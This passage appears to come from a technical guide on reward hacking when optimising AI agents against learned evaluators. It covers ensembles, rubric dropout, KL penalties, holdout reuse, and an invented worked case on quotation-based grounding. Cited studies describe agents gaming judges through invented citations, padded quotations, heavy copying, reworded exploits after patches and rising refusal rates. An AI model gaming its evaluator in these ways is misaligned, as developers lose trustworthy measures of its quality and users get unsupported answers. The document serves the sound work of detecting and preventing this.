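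The objection seems stronger than the reply, because treating every agent's answer as a bad example becomes a mistake once agents start giving good ones. Somebody then has to tell the good answers from the bad, which was the original problem. The proposal also has no experiments to show how such a contest would end. A developer can still use its idea of testing each new evaluator against exploits from all earlier rounds.

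### Using several evaluators

An ensemble scores each answer with several evaluators and combines the results. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) compares using the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for differences between the scores. The table applies these rules to invented scores from five evaluators.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
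|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Exploit of one evaluator | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.08 |
| Exploit of all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two cautious rules score the single-evaluator exploit below the good answer, while the average scores them equally, but none of the rules helps with the shared exploit.

Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds and measured quality with a gold model. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. All three ensembles improved final quality over a single evaluator, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With best-of-n up to 12,500 candidates, the cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but the plain average still overoptimised when the labels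 were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no noticeable loss of quality. A single evaluator needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the improvement. An ensemble can therefore let the developer optimise further before the agents start to get worse.

These evaluators learned from simulated labels, so their errors may have been unusually easy to average out. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preferences, found smaller benefits. They selected the best of 64 summaries and measured how often it scored higher under a larger reward model than a summary from the starting agent. The rate was 85.3% with a single evaluator, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretrained model, and 90% with an ensemble from five separately pretrained models.

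During reinforcement learning, even the ensemble of separately pretrained models rewarded features besides wordiness in summaries that its members mistook for quality. In the training data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries also copied longer passages from the source. The researchers suggest that evaluators can extrapolate in the same wrong way when answers differ greatly from the training data, so disagreement between evaluators is a poor warning sign for the most unusual answers.

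Rubric-based judges can provide some of this variety without more evaluators. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random 30–50% of each question's criteria at every training step. They scored all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. An agent could no longer count on being rewarded every time for a template that satisfied one particular criterion.

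In the main science run, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 67.5 without dropout and averaged 50.4 late in training. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8 and averaged 57.4. For medicine, the corresponding averages were 28.2 without dropout and 30.1 with half the criteria dropped. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse medical result than dropping none.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have been better than training to the end with dropout, so the method is most useful to a developer who can't measure quality often enough to find the peak. Dropout also doesn't help when two criteria are nearly the same, because dropping each independently with probability 50% removes both only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria together.

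### Limiting the optimisation

If the developer can't repair the evaluator, weaker optimisation may still give useful agents. Under the exponential tilt, an undeserved bonus of 0.5 multiplies an exploit's odds by about 148 when the KL penalty's weight $\lambda$ is 0.1, but by about 12 when $\lambda$ is raised to 0.2. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves more generally that the damage grows exponentially with the evaluator's error and with $1/\lambda$.

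The same paper gives a formula that a developer can use to choose $\lambda$ before training. Suppose people have labelled a sample of the starting agent's answers, with quality $q_i$ and evaluator score $r_i$ for answer $i$. The expected quality after ideal optimisation on a given question is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_i q_i\,e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/\lambda}}$$

This is a weighted average of the labels, and the weights favour high scores more strongly as $\lambda$ falls. The developer can calculate it for several values of $\lambda$ to see where quality starts to fall. The estimate becomes unreliable when a few answers carry most of the weight, and it can't account for an exploit that isn't in the sample.

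A more cautious approach is to optimise for the worst case among all plausible measures of quality. Liu and colleagues treat a measure as plausible if it has a chosen correlation $c$ with the evaluator score on the starting agent's behaviour. Let $m$ be the increase in average score, in standard deviations, and let $\chi^2$ measure how far the agent has moved from the starting agent. Specifically, $\chi^2$ is the average of $(\pi/\pi_0-1)^2$ over the starting agent's behaviour. In standard deviations, true quality then improves by at least

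$$c\,m-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$$

For best-of-n, $\chi^2$ is $n^2/(2n-1)-1$ if no two answers have the same score. The table gives the guaranteed change in quality for normally distributed scores.

| Candidates | Increase in evaluator score | Guaranteed change, correlation 0.7 | Guaranteed change, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | +0.31 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 1.03 | +0.38 | +0.72 |
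| 10 | 1.54 | +0.09 | +0.79 |
| 50 | 2.25 | −1.55 | +0.11 |

With a correlation of 0.7, the guarantee disappears at about 12 candidates. The earlier model with independent normal errors also has a correlation of about 0.7, yet choosing the best of 50 candidates raises expected quality by 1.6 standard deviations. The guarantee therefore greatly understates the improvement if the errors are harmless, but the developer may not know whether they are.

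Liu and colleagues trained agents on this worst-case objective in five settings, including simulated traffic control and a language model. These agents had better worst-case results than agents trained on one evaluator with a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour. However, the researchers had no principled way to choose the correlation, so they tried several values and selected ones ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for managing blood glucose. They also left out of the worst-case scores any attempt containing behaviour that the starting agent never showed, because the worst case for such attempts has no limit. The excluded attempts are the most likely to contain new exploits.

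### Rejecting agents or training against the test

A developer who has a test for bad agents can use it to reject them or add its result to the training score. These uses can have very different effects. Suppose 10% of the training methods a developer might try produce good agents. The test passes 90% of good agents and 10% of bad ones. If the developer tries methods at random and discards every agent that fails, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an agent that passes is good:

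$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}=\frac{10}{90}\times\frac{90}{10}=1$$

An agent that passes the test therefore has a 50% chance of being good, and the developer has to train between five and six agents on average to find one. If the developer instead trains agents to pass the test, bad agents may learn to pass while staying bad, and the chance that a passing agent is good could fall to 10%.

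Rejecting agents that fail a test helps much less if good agents are rare and the test is weak. If only 1% of agents are good and good agents pass twice as often as bad ones, the odds that a passing agent is good are 1/99 × 2, which is a chance of about 2%. Passing seven independent tests of the same strength would raise that chance to about 56%. Real tests tend to share mistakes, so passing seven of them would probably raise it less.

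The calculation also assumes that each new method has its own 10% chance of working. The methods may all depend on the same uncertain idea instead. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every method works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first agent passes, the chance that it is good is still 50%. But if two agents fail and the third passes, the odds are

$$\frac{0.1\times0.1^2\times0.9}{0.9\times0.9^2\times0.1}=\frac{1}{81}$$

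The third agent then has only about a 1% chance of being good. Most real cases lie between these extremes, so repeated failures should lower the developer's confidence in later passes. After several failures, the developer has good reason to change the approach instead of trying more versions of it.

In practice, developers also choose their next method based on what failed, which gradually turns rejection into optimisation against the test. In an evolutionary run, this happens automatically because the agents that pass become the parents. To keep the benefit of rejection, the developer has to replace a rejected agent with one from a separate run, and set a pass mark in advance instead of choosing the agent with the highest test score.

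Keeping a test out of training is not always better. Suppose using the weak test in training would raise the share of good agents from 1% to 30% but make the test useless afterwards. A 30% share would be much better than the 2% from rejection alone. The developer would still need another test to find out whether the training had worked, so the decision depends partly on how many independent tests are available.

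### How a held-out test wears out

A test can lose its value even if no agent trains on it. Each time the developer changes something in response to a result, the next version depends a little on the particular cases in the test.

Suppose the developer has 400 held-out answers, half of them supported, and tries 101 evaluators that guess at random. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but chance moves its measured accuracy up or down by 2 percentage points on average. The developer reverses the verdicts of every evaluator that scored below 50%, so the evaluators now average 52% on these answers. A majority vote is then right on about 66% of the 400 answers. With 401 evaluators, this rises to about 79%. On new answers, both votes would be right only half the time.

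A developer who keeps every small change that improves the test result can unintentionally fit the evaluator to the test, because some of those changes helped only by chance. The developer can reduce this overfitting by looking at the test less often, or by asking only whether a version passes instead of recording its exact score. Agents should not see the results either, which is why Anthropic hid one benchmark from the automated researchers in its study.

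Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed a more systematic remedy, the reusable holdout. A program keeps the held-out answers and returns results according to a fixed rule:

1. Measure the new version on both the training answers and the held-out answers.
2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, return only the training result.
3. If they differ by more, return the held-out result with some noise, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
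4. When the budget runs out, stop using the held-out answers.

When the results agree, the developer learns almost nothing about the held-out answers. In the example with random evaluators, suppose the developer also has 400 training answers and sets the threshold at 10 points. The two results would rarely differ by that much, so the developer would almost never learn which evaluators happened to do well on the held-out set. The number of questions the program can answer reliably can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the two results differ by a large amount on only a few of them.

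This remedy protects against overfitting to particular cases, but not against exploits that appear only after optimisation. The noise also hides small improvements, so the remedy works best with a large held-out set.

The developer should keep one final test unused until the agents are ready for a decision. Its cases should come from different sources than the training data, and it should include fresh answers from the chosen agents, labelled by people who have not worked on the repairs. The developer sets the pass mark before seeing any results and runs the test once. If the agents fail, the developer can use the failed cases to find out what went wrong, but the next version needs a new final test.

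## A worked case from first test to decision

The company that builds agents to answer questions from documents has trained an evaluator and must decide whether to optimise them against it. The company and all its numbers are invented, but the experiments described alongside them are real.

In each round of selection, the agents write many answers, the evaluator passes or rejects each one, and the company keeps those that pass. The next agents produce answers in the same mix as those kept.

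### The first test

Half the answers in the training data are supported. Quotations appear in 90% of the supported answers and 10% of the unsupported ones. The company holds back some of these examples and builds a four-cell test with 100 cases in each cell.

| Cell | Share of held-out answers | Evaluator passes | Evaluator is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, with a quotation | 45% | 98% | 98% |
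| Supported, without | 5% | 70% | 70% |
| Unsupported, with a quotation | 5% | 45% | 55% |
| Unsupported, without | 45% | 3% | 97% |

Weighting the last column by the shares gives a held-out accuracy of 94%, while weighting all four cells equally gives 80%. A program that checked only for quotation marks would score 90% and 50% on these measures, so the evaluator has learned something about support. But it passes 45% of unsupported answers that contain a quotation, compared with 3% of those that don't.

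Real checkers can have the same weakness. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) measures how much of the wording in answers to financial questions also appears in the source. In ordinary data, faithful answers scored about 0.21 higher than invented ones on a scale from 0 to 1. When the wrong answers were small edits of right ones, the gap shrank to 0.05. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) examines values that language models filled in from a conversation. Between 51% and 57% of the invented values appeared somewhere in the conversation, because models often stitch together unrelated fragments.

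An evaluator that only counted sources could favour agents that invent them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works exist. The preference model preferred answers from models with post-training (the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant) 86% of the time, mainly because those answers had more citations. The post-trained models also invented citations far more often than the raw ones, though Naboulsi did not show that training rewards were the cause.

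The company also can't assume that its evaluator treats quotations as people do. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared human preferences between scientific answers with those of four language-model judges, which could not open the cited sources. People were slightly less likely to prefer an answer with more citations. The effect was more than three times as strong for one judge and not significant for two others.

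### One round of selection

The starting agents write mostly unsupported answers without quotations.

| Kind of answer | Starting agents | Passing, per 100 answers written | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, with a quotation | 15% | 14.7 | 46.7% | 60.4% |
| Supported, without | 15% | 10.5 | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| Unsupported, with a quotation | 10% | 4.5 | 14.3% | 8.5% |
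| Unsupported, without | 60% | 1.8 | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| All answers | 100% | 31.5 | 100% | 100% |

Supported answers rise from 30% to 80% in one round. A company that tracked only this share would miss that unsupported answers with quotations also rise, from 10% to 14.3%. The evaluator passes only 45% of these answers, but it passes just 31.5% of answers overall, so their share grows by a factor of 45/31.5, or 1.43. This is the exponential-tilt rule applied to passing and failing instead of scores.

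To predict which exploit will spread first, the company can multiply how often the agents produce each kind of bad answer by how often the evaluator passes it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this product, which they call exposure, in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They taught a small language model to produce 14 kinds of empty answer at different rates, then trained it against language-model judges. The model exploited the judge in 12 of 33 such runs, and in all 12 the first exploit was the one with the highest exposure. The kind of answer the judge passed most often came first in only six of the 12. In the company's case, exposure is 4.5% for unsupported answers with quotations and 1.8% for those without.

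### How sure is the 45%?

The evaluator passed 45 of the 100 unsupported answers with quotations. The usual margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times0.55}{100}}\approx0.10$$

or about 10 percentage points either way. This formula is misleading when the rate is near 0% or 100%, where it gives a margin close to zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) therefore recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small tests, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for pass-or-fail data. Here the Wilson interval runs from 36% to 55%.

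That interval is precise enough for the decision. The evaluator passes 30% of the starting agents' other answers, so the share of unsupported answers with quotations grows whenever more than 30% of them pass. If the other rates are right, the interval corresponds to a share between 11.6% and 16.9% after one round. With only 20 cases, 9 passes would have given an interval from 26% to 66%, which includes 30%, so the company could not have predicted whether the share would rise or fall.

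### Would a second round fix it?

After one round, the average answer passes 76% of the time. Unsupported answers with quotations now pass much less often than average, so a second round of plain filtering lowers their share from 14.3% to about 8.5%. The company might conclude that more selection will eliminate these answers.

That works only if the agents find nothing new. The evaluator now passes 81% of the other answers, so a new variant would spread if it passed more often than that. Answers that join genuine fragments from distant pages might. Lyu and colleagues saw this happen in three of four runs where they had planted two patterns and the judge passed the rarer one more readily. In those three runs, the more common pattern spread first, but the rarer one had replaced it by the end.

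The share of supported answers containing quotations also rose, from 50% for the starting agents to 58% after one round and 66% after two, although the company never asked for quotations.

The averages also conceal the hard questions. The evaluator passes 84% of the starting agents' supported answers and 9% of their unsupported ones. If a share $\alpha$ of the answers to a question are supported, the share of passing answers that are unsupported is

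$$\frac{0.09\,(1-\alpha)}{0.84\,\alpha+0.09\,(1-\alpha)}$$

Over all questions, $\alpha$ is 30% and the result is 20%. For a hard question with $\alpha=5\%$, the result is 67%, even if the evaluator judges hard questions as well as easy ones.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version of this formula and checks the pattern on mathematics problems. Human experts judged 28% of passing solutions wrong when a language model needed two attempts to produce one, and 49% wrong when it needed five to eight. For the five-to-eight group, two language-model judges marked only 24% and 13% wrong, so the company should have people label the passing answers to hard questions.

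### After retraining

The company retrains the evaluator on new hard negatives and on supported answers without quotations, so that it doesn't simply learn to reject quotations. On new test cases, the retrained evaluator passes 85% of supported answers without quotations, up from 70%, and 10% of unsupported answers with quotations, down from 45%. The other two pass rates stay the same. The table compares one round from the same starting agents.

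| | Original evaluator | Retrained evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 94% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy with four equal cells | 80% | 92.5% |
| Supported after one round | 80% | 90.7% |
| Unsupported with a quotation after one round | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Unsupported without a quotation after one round | 5.7% | 6.0% |

The repair more than halves the share of unsupported answers, but held-out accuracy rises by only 2.5 points.

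The repair also covers only the fault that the company knew about. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar repair on a reward model for clinical counselling. The researchers added about 15,000 pairs aimed at known exploits to the original 30,000, and test accuracy went from 78.48% to 78.61%. Agents trained against the new model exploited it again, mostly in different ways. Their results on an outside benchmark rose and then fell, while their score from the reward model kept rising.

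In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), a language model searched newly repaired grading criteria for exploits and found another one in 247 of 293 cases. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that later outputs often kept the old exploit and only adapted its wording to the patch. If the company's hard negatives all use quotation marks, agents may switch to phrases like "as page 4 states" and keep using the same exploit.

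A low average pass rate can also hide an exploit. The evaluator passes 3% of unsupported answers without quotations. Suppose 2% of all the starting agents' answers use an unknown trick that passes 90% of the time, and the other unsupported answers without quotations never pass. The pass rate for the cell would still be 3%. After one round the trick would account for 6% of all answers, and a second round would not reduce that share, because the average pass rate would by then be about 90%. The company should therefore read the three answers in this cell that passed and look for more like them.

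### Before the full run

The retrained evaluator is good enough for a pilot but not yet for the full run, because the company has tested it mainly on mistakes its writers thought of. Before the full run, the company should get new hard negatives from people who had no part in the retraining. If many more than 10% of these pass, the evaluator has probably learned the first writers' style.

The annotators need a test too. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built GopherCite, which backs each answer with a verbatim quotation. They also showed raters correct answers with a random sentence from the right article as evidence, and the raters accepted only 3.5% of these. The company can run the same test on its own annotators. It should also give the annotators and the evaluator the whole document. GopherCite's reward model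 saw only the quotation, so its scores could not reflect whether the surrounding text contradicted it.

If a pilot optimises as hard as the planned run will, and people label 300 of its winners and find no unfamiliar exploit, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the share of winners that use such exploits.

The company also has to decide what it wants besides support. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained language models to raise the share of sentences that a checker found supported by the source passages. For one model, this share rose from 87% to 99%, mostly because the model copied more. Copied text grew from 39% to 73% of its answers, the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and it gave the right short answer less often. A KL penalty stopped the extra copying, but the model then refused more than twice as many questions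 as before training. A penalty on copying made it refuse 64.5% of questions.

Pham and colleagues therefore set limits on side effects. They counted it as a shortcut if copying, refusals or empty sentences rose by more than 3 points, or if answers fell below 85% of their original length. The company can set similar limits before the run. Otherwise, agents could reach 100% support by pasting in paragraphs.

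### During the run

The company can now compare its results with a forecast. After one round, 3.3% of answers should include a quotation but be unsupported, or about 10 in a sample of 300. A sample of roughly that size is also needed to detect a ten-point fall in support. Because the 10% pass rate comes from only 100 cases, up to about 17 such answers would still fit the forecast. If the company finds 30, the forecast is off, and it should stop and read those answers.

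A low error rate on single answers doesn't guarantee safety over a long run. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that false passes can accumulate when agents adapt to an evaluator's earlier verdicts. Wan and colleagues propose rescoring the agents at every checkpoint with a panel of other evaluators, because agents that have only learned to satisfy the training evaluator should fail the panel. The company still needs human labels, since the whole panel may reward quotations.

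### After the run

For the final test, annotators who took no part in the repairs label 300 new answers, and results on the hard questions are reported separately. If 272 answers are supported, as the one-round forecast implies, the Wilson interval runs from 87% to 93%. That would satisfy a company that requires at least 85%, but a company that requires 90% would need more labels or better agents.

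People should also compare the final answers with the starting agents' answers and choose the more useful one. In experiments by Pham and colleagues, every standard training method raised the share of supported sentences, but neither of two language-model judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the untrained model. A supported answer can also be false, because its source can be wrong. GopherCite's answers were often well supported but no more truthful on a set of questions about common misconceptions.

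The company should release the agents only if they meet the requirements for support and usefulness and stay within the side-effect limits. If they fail, the pattern of failure suggests what to do next.

| Pattern seen | Likely fault | Next test | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| High held-out accuracy, but one weak cell | The evaluator relies on a look-alike | Add and remove the feature in the same answers | Retrain with hard negatives and their counterparts |
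| Similar errors in all four cells | The evaluator is imprecise, or the labels are | Measure agreement between annotators | Clarify the rule, add labels and optimise gently |
| A failure passes more often than the answers it competes with | Selection will make it more common | Label more of the starting agents' answers | Repair the evaluator before the run |
| False passes concentrated on hard questions | Good answers are too rare there | Label passing answers by difficulty | Leave those questions out until the agents improve |
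| Score rises, the panel lags and human labels fall | The agents exploit this evaluator | Read the newest high-scoring answers | Stop, retrain on them and restart from the original agents |
| Score and panel rise, human labels fall | All the evaluators share a mistake | Have people find the supporting passage for each claim | Change the training labels or the evaluator's input |
| Support rises, but answers shrink, copy or refuse | The evaluator measures only part of what the company wants | Compare usefulness with the starting agents | Add the missing qualities to the score and repeat the checks |
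| An old exploit returns in new wording | The repair was too narrow | Ask new writers to attack the evaluator | Retrain on varied examples, or stop using the evaluator for optimisation |
| One line of agents suddenly scores far above its parents | The line may have inherited an exploit | Label the first high scorer and its parents | If it is an exploit, remove every descendant and copy |
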